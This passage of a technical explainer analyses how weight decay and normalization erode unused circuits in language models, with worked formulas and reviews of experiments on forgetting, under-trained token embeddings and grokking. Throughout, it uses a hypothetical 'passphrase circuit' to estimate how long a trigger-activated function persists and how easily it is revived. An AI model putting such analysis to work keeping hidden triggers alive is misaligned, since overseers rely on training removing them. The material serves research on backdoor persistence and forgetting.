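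A product of two matrices also responds differently from a single matrix when the gradients supporting it are weak. The gradient on each matrix is proportional to the other matrix, so as both shrink, the gradients supporting them shrink too. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work this out for a simple linear network with an L2 penalty. If a component of the product would have strength s without the penalty, training with the penalty settles at s − λ, or at zero if λ is at least s. A single matrix would settle at s/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.4, a component of strength 0.3 disappears from the product, while a single matrix would keep it at about 0.21.

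In experiments with decoupled weight decay, Kobayashi and colleagues found lower rank in both the query-key and the value-output products. Han and colleagues found it only in the query-key product. In their experiments, the value-output product stayed close to full rank even at λ = 1.0, which suggests that the training data support most of what attention heads can copy.

### Gated feed-forward layers

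Feed-forward layers process each token separately. A plain one has an incoming and an outgoing matrix, so k = 2. Many recent models use a gated design called SwiGLU, which has two incoming matrices. One produces a signal and the other produces a gate input z. The layer multiplies the signal by SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) is a sigmoid between 0 and 1. An outgoing matrix then maps the result to the residual stream.

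The signal and the outgoing matrix each contribute 1 to the exponent. The gate's contribution depends on z. Differentiating SiLU gives a total of

k = 3 + z(1 − σ(z))

Near zero, SiLU(z) is about z/2, so the gate contributes 1 to k, and k is 3. For large positive z, the sigmoid is close to 1 and k is again about 3. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *PowLU* that SwiGLU is approximately quadratic for large positive inputs, which matches k = 3 because the outgoing matrix adds a third factor. In between, k peaks at about 3.3. For example, a unit whose gate input starts at 4 keeps 11% of its output after one half-life, slightly less than the 12.5% that k = 3 predicts.

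If the gate input z is negative, k is lower. It is about 2.3 at z = −1 and turns negative below about −3.1, where shrinking the weights at first increases the output. For example, the gate is almost closed at z = −10. After one half-life, z rises to −5 and the unit's tiny output grows about 18-fold, even though the other two matrices also decay. The unit may then receive larger gradients on ordinary text, which would make it less completely unused. As the weights shrink further, z approaches zero and k approaches 3.

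The exponent k depends on the gate's activation function. Jiang and colleagues propose a replacement for SiLU that limits very large outputs. With the setting they chose, the function is roughly cubic for small positive gate inputs, so k would approach 5.

### Thresholds and margins

A gradual loss of output can cause a sudden loss of function. Suppose a circuit affects the model's answer only if its output exceeds some cutoff, and its output is initially M times that cutoff. M is the circuit's margin. The circuit fails when e^(−kS) falls to 1/M, which takes

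(half-life/k) × log₂ M

steps at a constant learning rate. A circuit with a fourfold margin and k = 2 fails after exactly one half-life, or 23,100 steps in the worked example. The logarithm means that even large margins do not buy much time:

| Margin | Half-lives until failure, k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

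A competing signal often sets the cutoff. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and applies softmax to get probabilities. Circuits add to these logits. Suppose a passphrase circuit adds 8 to the logit of an unusual answer, while circuits that the training data maintain add 2 to the logit of the usual one. If these are the only possible answers, the unusual one starts with a probability of 99.8%. If k = 2, the passphrase circuit's contribution falls to 2 after one half-life, and the two answers are equally likely.

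The model's behavior switches abruptly at that point if it always chooses the most likely token, but changes more smoothly if it samples from the probabilities. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly attributes a sharp jump in behavior during fine-tuning to a smooth crossing of a softmax threshold.

If the competing circuit is also unused and has the same k, both outputs shrink by the same factor and the stronger one stays stronger. A circuit therefore fails at a definite time only if its competitor's output shrinks more slowly or not at all.

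Margins in real models are hard to predict, but circuits that once helped reduce the training loss are unlikely to have margins close to 1. Varma and colleagues point out that even after a circuit gives every correct answer the highest logit, larger logits still reduce the loss, so training keeps strengthening the circuit until weight decay balances the gradient.

The product rule matters most for circuits that fall out of use in the middle of pretraining. In Llama 3 405B, a circuit with k = 2 that fell out of use at the midpoint would keep 40% of its weight size by the end of pretraining but only 16% of its output, so it would fail even if its output had started at four times the cutoff. The rule changes little in reinforcement learning. At η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.1, a circuit with k = 3 loses 0.3% of its output in 10,000 updates, so only a circuit already at its cutoff would fail.

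### Biases that do not decay

The simple power rule fails when biases are exempt from weight decay. Suppose a ReLU unit's weighted inputs sum to 4 when the passphrase appears, and a bias of −2 reduces this to 2. If the bias decays along with the weights, the unit's output times its outgoing weight follows the rule with k = 2, and a fourfold margin lasts one half-life. If the bias stays at −2, the margin lasts only 0.55 half-lives. After one half-life, the weighted inputs sum to 2, the bias cancels them, and the unit outputs zero.

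A positive bias has the opposite effect. If the inputs add up to 1 and a bias exempt from decay adds another 1, the fourfold margin lasts 1.45 half-lives. But the bias would activate the unit on ordinary text unless the other inputs there were negative enough to offset it, so such a unit is less likely to be unused.

Biases can keep a network's output from scaling as a power of its weights, even if the biases decay too. A bias in a late layer passes through fewer matrices than a signal from the first layer, so its contribution shrinks more slowly. To preserve the scaling, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) keeps biases only in the first layer.

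### Weakened and erased functions

A circuit that no longer affects the model's answers may still be largely intact. Apart from noise, its unused weights keep their relative sizes as they shrink, so they still encode the same function at lower strength. A stronger input can compensate for this. For example, after one half-life, a circuit with k = 2 and no biases produces its original output if the input is four times as strong. A user can't make a token four times as strong, but a prompt with several cues for the same circuit might activate it more strongly. A researcher with access to the model can amplify its internal signals directly.

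A small but consistent gradient can also restore the circuit, since AdamW scales it up. The following table applies this to the passphrase circuit, assuming weights of 0.02, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a gradient that always points toward the old values:

| Half-lives of decay | Weight size | Circuit output | Probability of the unusual answer | Full-size steps to restore the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
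| 0 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 50% | 88% | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 18% | 50 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 13% | 58 |

A circuit's weight size, its output on the triggering input and how easily it can be relearned are different measures. One half-life of decay takes 23,100 steps, and retraining could reverse it in as few as 33. Relearning would take longer in practice because the gradient is noisy. The gradient on each of the circuit's two matrices also shrinks as the other matrix shrinks, so the noise obscures it more as decay continues. In a toy model, Varma and colleagues use this dependence to make a circuit learn slowly by starting one of its two factors at a small value.

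The ReLU unit whose bias is exempt from weight decay is an exception. After one half-life, its weights are still half their original size, but it outputs zero even on the passphrase. Its weights then receive no gradient, so retraining on the passphrase can't revive it unless other weights change its input.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured output, internal representations and relearning separately. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three. The models soon almost stopped producing the other three, but for orders of magnitude more steps they still represented them internally as equivalent to the three in use. Gradients rather than decay suppressed the output, which fell just as quickly without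 weight decay as with it. Without decay, accumulated gradient noise eventually destroyed the representations. With strong enough decay, the representations disappeared sooner, after on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps.

Luo and colleagues then retrained one model on the full grammar, starting from different points in its fine-tuning. While the representations survived, the model relearned the rules at the top three of the grammar's four levels faster than a new network learned them. Once the representations were gone, it relearned only the top level's rules faster. Longer fine-tuning slowed relearning even while the representations were intact, because it made the unused expansions less probable and retraining had to reverse this.

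They saw a similar pattern in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but recovered the ability immediately if retraining began before its French representations deteriorated. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), which studies attempts to remove knowledge from language models, likewise finds that small changes near the logits can ruin a model's test scores while its internal features stay intact.

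## What normalization layers change

If a normalization layer rescales a circuit's output, the output may stay the same while the weights behind it shrink. Language models contain many of these layers, which keep signals at a similar size throughout the network. The most common type, RMSNorm, divides a vector x by its root-mean-square (RMS) size:

RMSNorm(x) = g · x / √(mean of x² + ε)

The gain g rescales each component, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. When x halves, its RMS halves too, so the output hardly changes as long as the RMS is well above √ε.

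### Scale invariance and its consequences

A set of weights w is scale-invariant if multiplying all of them by the same positive number leaves the loss unchanged:

L(αw) = L(w) for every α > 0

Two facts about the gradient follow. Differentiating both sides with respect to α, and then setting α = 1, gives

w · ∇L(w) = 0

so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives α∇L(αw) = ∇L(w), or

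∇L(αw) = ∇L(w)/α

so the gradient doubles when the weights halve. The reason is geometric. Only the direction of w affects the loss, and a step of a given length turns a short vector further than a long one.

The gradient of scale-invariant weights is at right angles to the weight vector, so it can't maintain their overall size against weight decay. Their size comes from the updates, because a step at right angles to a vector always makes it longer. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) points out that without weight decay this growth never stops, and each update has a smaller relative effect than the one before.

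Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that decay changes a normalized network's effective learning rate and does not make its function simpler. The effective learning rate measures how far an update moves the weights relative to their size. In plain gradient descent it is η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so halving the weights quadruples it. Under Adam it is η/‖w‖, so halving the weights only doubles it, because Adam removes the scale of the gradient but not the scale of the weights.

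Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, proved that for gradient descent without momentum on scale-invariant weights, training with decay produces exactly the same sequence of functions as training without decay but with the learning rate multiplied by (1 − ηλ)⁻² at every step. They trained an image classifier without decay in this way, raising the learning rate by 48% in each pass through the data. Its weights grew exponentially, but the network remained well behaved.

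The inverse relation between the size of weights and the size of their gradients also appears in language models. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, tracked the query, key and value matrices of a 1.2-billion-weight model trained with AdamW. As the learning rate fell, the matrices shrank and their gradients grew.

### How fast the direction turns

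When a scale-invariant block of weights is in use, updates lengthen its weight vector and decay shortens it until the two effects balance. Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium because the vector's length stays constant while its direction keeps turning.

When noise dominates the gradients, this is the same balance that sets the noise floor. Each gradient moves the weights by a total distance u at right angles to w, which adds u² to the squared length and offsets the 2ηλ‖w‖² that decay removes. The angle is therefore

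u/‖w‖ = √(2ηλ)

At η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, one gradient turns the weights by a total of 0.0077 radians, or 0.44 degrees, which AdamW spreads over several steps. The turn in a single step is this total multiplied by √((1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)), or about 0.10 degrees when β₁ = 0.9.

Each turn θ goes in a new random direction, so it multiplies the overlap with the old direction (the cosine of the angle between them) by cos θ. For a small angle, this is about 1 − θ²/2, or 1 − ηλ. After t steps, the overlap is

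e^(−ηλt)

which has the same time constant, 1/(ηλ), as the size of an unused weight. After one half-life of 23,100 steps, the overlap is 0.5 and the weights point 60 degrees away from their old direction. The individual turns add up to more than 28 full circles, but they mostly cancel because the directions are random.

Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, model plain gradient descent as a continuous random process, and their equations imply the same rate of fading at equilibrium. They call ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. In their experiments with normalized image classifiers, a network trained long enough at a fixed ηλ settled into a state that did not depend on the earlier phases of training. They conjecture that settling takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). If so, the time constant describes how long both the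 network's weights and its behavior depend on past training.

Wen, Dang and colleagues varied η and λ while holding their product at 0.0004. Doubling η and halving λ roughly doubled the size of the query and key matrices they measured, but the training loss hardly changed. The size of a normalized matrix is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the model uses it.

### Where transformers are scale-invariant

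Most current language models normalize the residual stream before using it as the input to each layer. This does not make the layer's weights scale-invariant, because they act on the vector after normalization. If a feed-forward layer's output matrix is halved, the layer adds half as much to the residual stream.

The next normalization layer divides by the size of the whole residual stream, so it restores very little of the strength a single circuit loses to decay. Suppose a passphrase circuit adds a vector of length 1 to a stream whose other contents have length 10 and are at right angles to it. If two of the circuit's matrices decay for one half-life, each matrix halves and the length of the circuit's contribution falls to 0.25. The stream's total length barely changes, from 10.05 to 10.003. After normalization, the circuit's signal is at 25.1% of its original strength instead of 25%.

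Query-key normalization does make the query and key weights scale-invariant. It normalizes each head's queries and keys before the head computes attention scores, so shrinking a head's whole query or key matrix does not change the scores. This removes the fastest kind of failure in attention heads. In the Gemma 2B example, one half-life of decay reduced a token's signal to about 1/400. If that head had query-key normalization and none of its weights were in use, its attention would stay on the token, and the signal would fall only to a quarter as the value and output matrices each halved.

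Some designs also normalize the output of an attention or feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream. This makes the layer's outgoing matrix scale-invariant as a whole, and also the value matrix in attention. The gate matrix of a SwiGLU layer is not scale-invariant, because SiLU's output is not proportional to its input.

Wen, Dang and colleagues describe many matrices in language models as only approximately scale-invariant. Kosson and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-2 with a version that normalizes the weights of every unit. In the ordinary model, the formula predicted how fast the weights turned reasonably well for most layers, but some turned faster or slower. The ordinary model's gradients also had a small but consistent component that pushed the weights' overall size up and offset part of the decay. Strictly scale-invariant weights cannot have this component.

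The gain of a normalization layer could also compensate for shrinking weights. Multiplying a matrix directly after the layer by c and dividing the gain by c leaves the function unchanged. Gains usually don't decay, so they change only if they receive gradients. If training raised a gain to keep the functions in use at full strength, the larger gain would also amplify any unused weights applied to the same normalized vector. But the optimizer can equally well restore the used weights, which wouldn't amplify the unused ones.

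### Whole blocks and parts of blocks

Normalization protects an unused function best when the whole normalized block is unused. No weight in the block then receives a gradient, so weight decay shrinks them all by the same factor, and the block's direction and function stay the same. If only part of the block is unused, that part shrinks while the rest keeps its size, so it becomes a smaller share of the block.

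In a simple case, two parts of a layer contribute equally to a normalized vector, at right angles to each other. Each part's share of the vector's length is 1/√2, or 0.71. Training maintains the first part, while the second, which depends on one unused matrix, halves. The second part's share is then

0.5 / √(1² + 0.5²) = 0.45

and the first part's share rises to 0.89. Normalization slows the loss slightly, because the unused part keeps 63% of its original output instead of 50%. After more time, the benefit amounts to half a half-life.

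The protection lasts longer when the unused part dominates the vector. If it initially makes up a fraction s of the squared length and then shrinks to a fraction f of its size, it keeps

f / √(1 − s + sf²)

of its normalized output:

| Unused part's initial share of the squared length | Output after 1 half-life | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 63% | 18% | 0.14% |
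| 99% | 99% | 78% | 1% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An unused part eventually fades even if it starts with 99% of the squared length. Only a completely unused block keeps its function indefinitely, apart from the effect of ε.

Li and Arora's equivalence explains why shrinking only some of the weights matters even when the network's overall scale does not. In the equivalent run without decay, unused weights keep their size while the weights in use grow exponentially, so the unused weights' share of the block shrinks at the same rate as in the run with decay.

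The effect of normalizing a layer's outputs depends on how much the used and unused parts of the layer each contribute to the output on the input that triggers the unused function. If the used part produced no output whenever the passphrase appeared, normalization would completely restore the unused part's output, even though both parts belong to the same matrix. The used part is unlikely to be completely inactive in a language model, because many units respond to almost any token.

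The type of normalization also determines which weights form a block. Kosson and colleagues explain that batch normalization, common in image classifiers, makes each unit's incoming weights scale-invariant separately. Layer normalization, a close relative of RMSNorm, does so only for the layer's weights as a whole. A unit that never activates could therefore keep its function under batch normalization, but under layer normalization its weights would shrink relative to the rest of the layer.

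Completely unused blocks are probably rare in language models, because Miahi and Belilovsky found that nearly all weights receive some gradient even in reinforcement learning. One possible example is an expert (a separate feed-forward layer) that a mixture-of-experts model never selects on the training data. But its outgoing matrix would be scale-invariant only if the model normalized the expert's output.

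A block that does survive this way becomes easier to overwrite as it shrinks. The following table shows how far one full-size update at right angles to the weights would turn them, if they started at 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.0003:

| Half-lives without a gradient | Weight size | Turn from one full-size update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.9° |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.7° |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 6.8° |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 86° |

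After ten half-lives, one update is 15 times as large as the weights and replaces almost all of their old direction. Even at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, typical of reinforcement learning, each full-size update would turn the weights by about 3 degrees, compared with 0.003 degrees if they were still at 0.02. If a later training stage sent gradients to the block, a function that survived pretraining in this way could therefore disappear within a few dozen updates.

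Li, Lyu and Arora observed a related instability when they trained a normalized image classifier on 1,000 images with plain gradient descent. The network repeatedly reached 100% training accuracy and then lost it. Whenever the loss was low, the gradients were too small to offset decay, so the weights shrank until an update changed their direction too much. AdamW's updates don't grow with the gradient, but they still change the direction of smaller weights more.

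### When ε ends the protection

RMSNorm can restore a vector's size only while its RMS r is well above √ε. The RMS after normalization, ignoring the gain, is

r / √(r² + ε)

When r equals √ε, the normalization layer's output is 71% of its full value. Below that point, the divisor stays close to √ε, so the output shrinks in proportion to the input, as it would without normalization.

Liu and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ as the usual values of ε, so √ε is usually 0.0032 or 0.001. A vector with an initial RMS of 0.02 decays to the 0.0032 threshold after log₂(0.02/0.0032), or about 2.7, half-lives. This takes about 61,500 steps at η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. Reaching the 0.001 threshold takes 4.3 half-lives.

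| Half-lives | RMS before normalization | RMS after, ε = 10⁻⁵ | RMS after, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.00008 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The thresholds apply to the RMS of the vector that the layer normalizes, which can be much larger than that of the weights. If a head computes its queries from 4,096 normalized inputs with random weights of about 0.02, the queries have an RMS of about 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.3. They would reach the first threshold only after 8.7 half-lives. Of the six pretraining runs compared earlier, only OLMoE-1B-7B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were that long. If two decaying matrices produce the vector, it reaches the threshold in half the time.

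The constant ε also limits how much the gradient can grow. When the vector's size is well above √ε, the gradient that passes back through the layer grows as the vector shrinks. Liu and colleagues show that below √ε, the layer multiplies the gradient by a fixed factor of up to 1/√ε, which is 316 or 1,000 for the two usual values of ε. The near-zero embedding rows of absent tokens are far below √ε, so normalization no longer restores their size.

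### Optimizers that fix the size of the weights

If weight decay mainly controls how fast normalized weights turn, developers can set that speed directly. Van Laarhoven tried rescaling the weights to a fixed length after every update. Wen, Dang and colleagues developed Hyperball, a version for language models that works with either Adam or Muon. It fixes each matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, at its starting value R. At each step, Hyperball moves the matrix by a distance of ηR, where η is the learning rate, and then rescales it to norm R. The learning rate is therefore approximately the angle, in radians, that the matrix turns at each step.

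In models of up to 1.2 billion weights, AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more data to match Muon with Hyperball, and about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary decay. An 8-billion-weight model also reached a lower loss with Hyperball than with AdamW, though its developers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

Removing λ does not make unused weights permanent, because the rescaling shrinks them instead. If an update is perpendicular to the matrix, it lengthens the matrix from R to R√(1 + η²). Rescaling then reduces every weight by a fraction of about η²/2, and only the weights in use receive updates that make up for this. Momentum increases the shrinkage because successive updates point in similar directions and lengthen the matrix more. With β₁ = 0.9 and mostly random gradients, Wen, Dang and colleagues' analysis of momentum implies a reduction of about 9.5η² per step when Hyperball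 is used with Adam. The half-life of an unused part of the matrix is then about

0.073/η² steps

A Hyperball learning rate of about 0.0018 gives the same half-life, 23,100 steps, as the AdamW example.

Under Hyperball, the half-life of unused weights is inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate quadruples the half-life. Under AdamW, it only doubles. Unused weights are therefore even safer from shrinkage late in training than they are under AdamW. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, 12.5% of the total shrinkage happens in the second half of a Hyperball run, compared with 25% under AdamW. A matrix that receives no updates needs no rescaling, so it keeps both its size and its function.

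Other optimizers fix different norms. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes MuonSphere and SSO, which fix the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Both also rescale the whole matrix, so an unused part still shrinks when updates would otherwise increase that norm. The method in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) fixes the Frobenius norm but adds learnable magnitudes.

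Kosson and colleagues' rotational optimizers instead fix the length of each unit's incoming weight vector. A unit that never activates therefore keeps its incoming weights at full size throughout training. Its outgoing weights still shrink because they belong to vectors that other functions also use. For a plain feed-forward unit, the circuit's output would fall to half, rather than a quarter, in each half-life.

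These methods often use a standard optimizer for some parameters. Wen, Dang and colleagues use Adam without weight decay for embeddings and normalization gains, because the size of these parameters can carry information. An absent token's input embedding would therefore not shrink.

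## Experiments on how fast unused content disappears

The half-life formula predicts the size of completely unused weights almost exactly. It is less accurate for memorized text and whole circuits, because gradients can erase them long before decay would or preserve them for many half-lives.

### Embeddings of absent tokens

The input embeddings of absent tokens provide the cleanest test. The near-zero rows in OLMoE-1B-7B have about the length that the formula predicts, and Liu and colleagues found that all but one of the 251 rows have lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹². Randomly initialized rows of this width vary in length by about 1.56% (one standard deviation), and these rows varied by 1.59% after 38 half-lives. Decay therefore shrank all of them by almost the same factor, and nothing else changed them noticeably.

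Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment to separate the effect of decay from that of missing gradients. They trained four small Mamba models, which carry information between tokens in a running state instead of using attention. The training data never contained 500 of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary. Two models had separate input and output embedding tables, and the other two each used a single table for both. In each pair, they applied weight decay to the embeddings of only one model.

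Training lasted 3,000 steps with η = 0.003 and λ = 0.1, so an unused row should keep (1 − 0.0003)³⁰⁰⁰, or 40.7%, of its length. In the model with separate tables and decay, the absent tokens' 500 input rows matched the formula to five significant digits. In the other three models, these rows stayed at their normal size, so with a shared table, the gradients from output predictions were enough to offset decay. This experiment covers only 1.3 half-lives, but together with OLMoE it confirms the formula for both short and long runs.

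Liu and colleagues surveyed 291 published repositories and found rows shorter than 10⁻⁶ in 92 of them. In 25 of these, the tokenizer never produces any of the affected tokens when it splits text. They identified such tokens with a test from Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), an earlier search for under-trained tokens. The test converts a token to text and back, and checks whether the same token returns. The other 67 repositories had near-zero rows for ordinary strings, including fragments of Telugu and Basque words, Mongolian words, pieces of code, and chat tags. These 67 repositories included 47 of the 152 transformers and 20 of the 38 gated models (a group that includes Mamba) with separate tables.

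The survey probably missed many rows that had decayed only partway. A row that starts with a length of about 1 needs 20 half-lives to fall below 10⁻⁶. Of the six pretraining runs compared earlier, only OLMoE's lasted that long.

A near-zero row can also stay near zero after its token appears in the data. In some gated models, such a token produces embedding gradients above 10³⁰. Training software usually clips gradients, which means scaling them all down when their combined size is too large. Here their combined size overflows 32-bit arithmetic and becomes infinite, so clipping multiplies every gradient by zero. When Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu, this happened on about 20% of the steps. A row that caused an overflow on first use got no gradient update, while decay shrank it slightly further. Clipping the embedding gradients separately let the rows recover at their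 first update and grow from 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ or less to a median of 0.010.

### Forgotten benchmark questions

The embedding of a token absent from the training data contains only random starting values, so its decay doesn't show how long learned content lasts. Memorized text is a more realistic test, although the weights that store it probably serve other functions too.

Bordt and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight model on 2.5 billion tokens, then added questions from standard language-model benchmarks to the next 2.5 billion, so that the model saw each question between 4 and 144 times. They then continued training on other text and compared the model's performance on these questions with its performance on 10,000 questions it had never seen. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the difference in loss had shrunk considerably, but the model was still more accurate on the questions it had seen.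 After about 12.5 billion tokens, this advantage had disappeared, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

Repeating the later training with four values of λ showed that stronger decay caused much faster forgetting. The plots cover 62,500 steps at λ = 0.1 but only 120 steps at the strongest setting. In every run, the difference in loss shrank faster than the old updates' direct contribution to the weights.

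At the common setting of λ = 0.1, new gradients caused most of the forgetting, and decay helped remove what was left. In a run without decay, the model still forgot most of what it had memorized, only somewhat more slowly. A statistically significant difference in accuracy remained at the point where the run with λ = 0.1 had none. The faster forgetting alone would not show that new gradients erased the questions, because if the memorized answers depended on two or three decaying matrices in a row, their effect would also shrink faster than the weights.

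Another variant of the experiment confirms that new gradients matter. After the model had memorized the questions, Bordt and colleagues trained it repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new text. The difference in loss then leveled off above zero, although the weights were still decaying and decay alone would have kept reducing the difference. Either the gradients from the repeated text supported some of the memorizing weights, or the model needed new text to overwrite them.

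The timing of the repetitions also mattered. In other runs, the models did best on questions spread evenly throughout training. If only the decay of old updates determined what a model remembers, they should have done best on questions they saw near the end. The result fits the earlier calculation that rare gradients can offset decay.

Bordt and colleagues also took partly trained versions of two larger models, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, showed them questions from four benchmarks four times each, and continued pretraining. OLMo-7B's accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on average, and 87% of this gain disappeared over the next 25,000 steps. OLMo-1B lost 96% of a 15-point gain in about 3,500 steps.

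The following table compares these losses with what decay alone would remove, assuming λ = 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003:

| Model | Steps | Accuracy gain lost | Weight lost to decay | Output lost, k = 2 | Output lost, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 3,500 | 96% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| OLMo-7B | 25,000 | 87% | 53% | 78% | 89% |

Weight decay can't explain the result for OLMo-1B. It would need a learning rate of about 0.003 to remove 96% of a three-matrix circuit's output in 3,500 steps, which is nearly eight times the highest peak rate in the pretraining runs compared earlier.

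The result for OLMo-7B is less clear, because under these assumptions weight decay alone would make a circuit with k = 3 lose about as much as was observed. But the model was about 60% of the way through pretraining, when learning rates have usually fallen well below their peak. At half the assumed rate, the weights would lose 31% and the circuit's output would fall by 68%, so overwriting probably accounts for much of the loss in this model too.

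Model size also affected forgetting. When Bordt and colleagues stretched OLMo-1B's forgetting curve by a factor of 5.9, the ratio of the two models' sizes, the result closely matched OLMo-7B's curve. The half-life formula doesn't include the number of weights, so weight decay would explain this match only if ηλ differed by a similar factor between the two runs.

Accuracy can also exaggerate forgetting. After only four repetitions, the model may score the right answer just slightly above the others, so a small change in the weights can make it answer wrongly even though much of the memory could remain. Bordt and colleagues caution that models may forget random strings and other unique sequences at a different rate from benchmark questions.

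### Testing a model on its old training data

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured forgetting by computing a finished model's loss on each batch from its own training run. They plotted the losses in the order in which the model had seen the batches. All the batches came from the same mix of data, with no special text inserted, so the curve would be flat if the model remembered them equally well. They measured about 600 such curves, for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights.

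For each update, they calculated its share of the moving average that makes up the final weights. For an update made at step i, this coefficient is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − η_Tλ)

where T is the last step. The coefficient is small for early updates because they have decayed. It is also small for updates made when the learning rate is close to zero, which hardly decay but change little in the first place. When a 610-million-weight model's learning rate fell to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, the final model did best on batches from before the drop, not on the most recent ones.

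This may explain why Meta's developers saw no improvement in Llama 3 405B's score on math problems after training it on similar problems at the very end of pretraining. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this phase contained 40 million tokens, or about three steps, and that the learning rate was almost zero by then.

The coefficients alone don't fully predict the curves, because models forget early batches faster than decay implies. If t is the fraction of training completed when the model saw a batch, the shape of the curve is approximately

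1 − c^0.5 × t^m

where c is the rescaled coefficient and 1 is the level of a forgotten batch. With m = 4, for example, a batch seen halfway through training would lower the curve only 1/16 as much as one with the same coefficient at the end. Bergsma and colleagues found a rule for m from the smallest models. The rule then predicted the curves of larger models with a correlation of about 0.98.

They attribute the extra forgetting to changes in the rest of the model. An early update reduces the loss on its batch given the values of the other weights at that time. As later gradients change those weights, the same update reduces that loss less, even if decay has hardly shrunk it.

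To test this, they compared two 3.9-billion-weight models with the same data, batch size, learning rates and λ. The first started from random weights and the second from a model already trained on 900 billion tokens. The coefficients were identical, but the curves differed much as the formula predicted. In the second run, t started near 1, so the extra forgetting almost disappeared. Because decay was the same in both runs, the difference must come from how much the later gradients changed the model.

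Models trained with the same type of learning-rate schedule had similar curves whenever their time constants covered the same fraction of training, whether Bergsma and colleagues changed the learning rate, λ or the batch size to set that fraction. Decay therefore strongly affects which training data a model remembers, but gradients can make it forget early data sooner. These curves measure memory of ordinary text, which shares weights with everything else the model has learned. Later gradients might erase less of a more isolated circuit.

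### Grokking and the removal of memorizing weights

Grokking lets researchers observe more closely how a whole circuit disappears. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and, much later, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied this in one-layer transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The team trained the models on 30% of the possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

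By taking the network apart, they found that it eventually learned an algorithm that represents numbers as rotations around a circle. The algorithm uses only a few frequencies, so they could remove it from the model's output and measure how well the remaining, memorizing part did on the training examples. Training had three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Length in half-lives | Unused weight remaining after the phase |
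|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | 11.5 | 0.03% |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | 6.6 | 1% |

The last two columns follow from the experiments' settings. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the half-life is 693 steps, about a thirtieth of the 23,100 steps in the worked example. The experiments used all the training data in every update, so each pass through the data was one step.

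During circuit formation, the new algorithm gradually took over answering the training examples, and the memorizing part became worse at answering them. But enough of the memorizing part remained to worsen the answers to new questions, even though this phase lasted more than 11 half-lives. If gradients had stopped maintaining the memorizing weights at the start, those weights would have shrunk to 0.03% of their size by the end. Gradients must therefore have maintained some of them for thousands of steps.

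During cleanup, the total size of the weights dropped sharply and the network began to answer new questions correctly. This phase lasted 6.6 half-lives, long enough for decay to remove 99% of an unsupported weight. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay removed the memorizing weights once gradients had built a new circuit that could replace them. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, and they took longer to grok with weaker decay. With the worked example's settings, 6.6 half-lives would take about 153,000 steps.

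If weight decay determines how soon grokking happens, the delay before it should be inversely proportional to ηλ. *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted this dependence on λ and tested it with the same addition task. The prediction held only in part, because very strong decay disrupted training and the network generalized sooner than expected under very weak decay.

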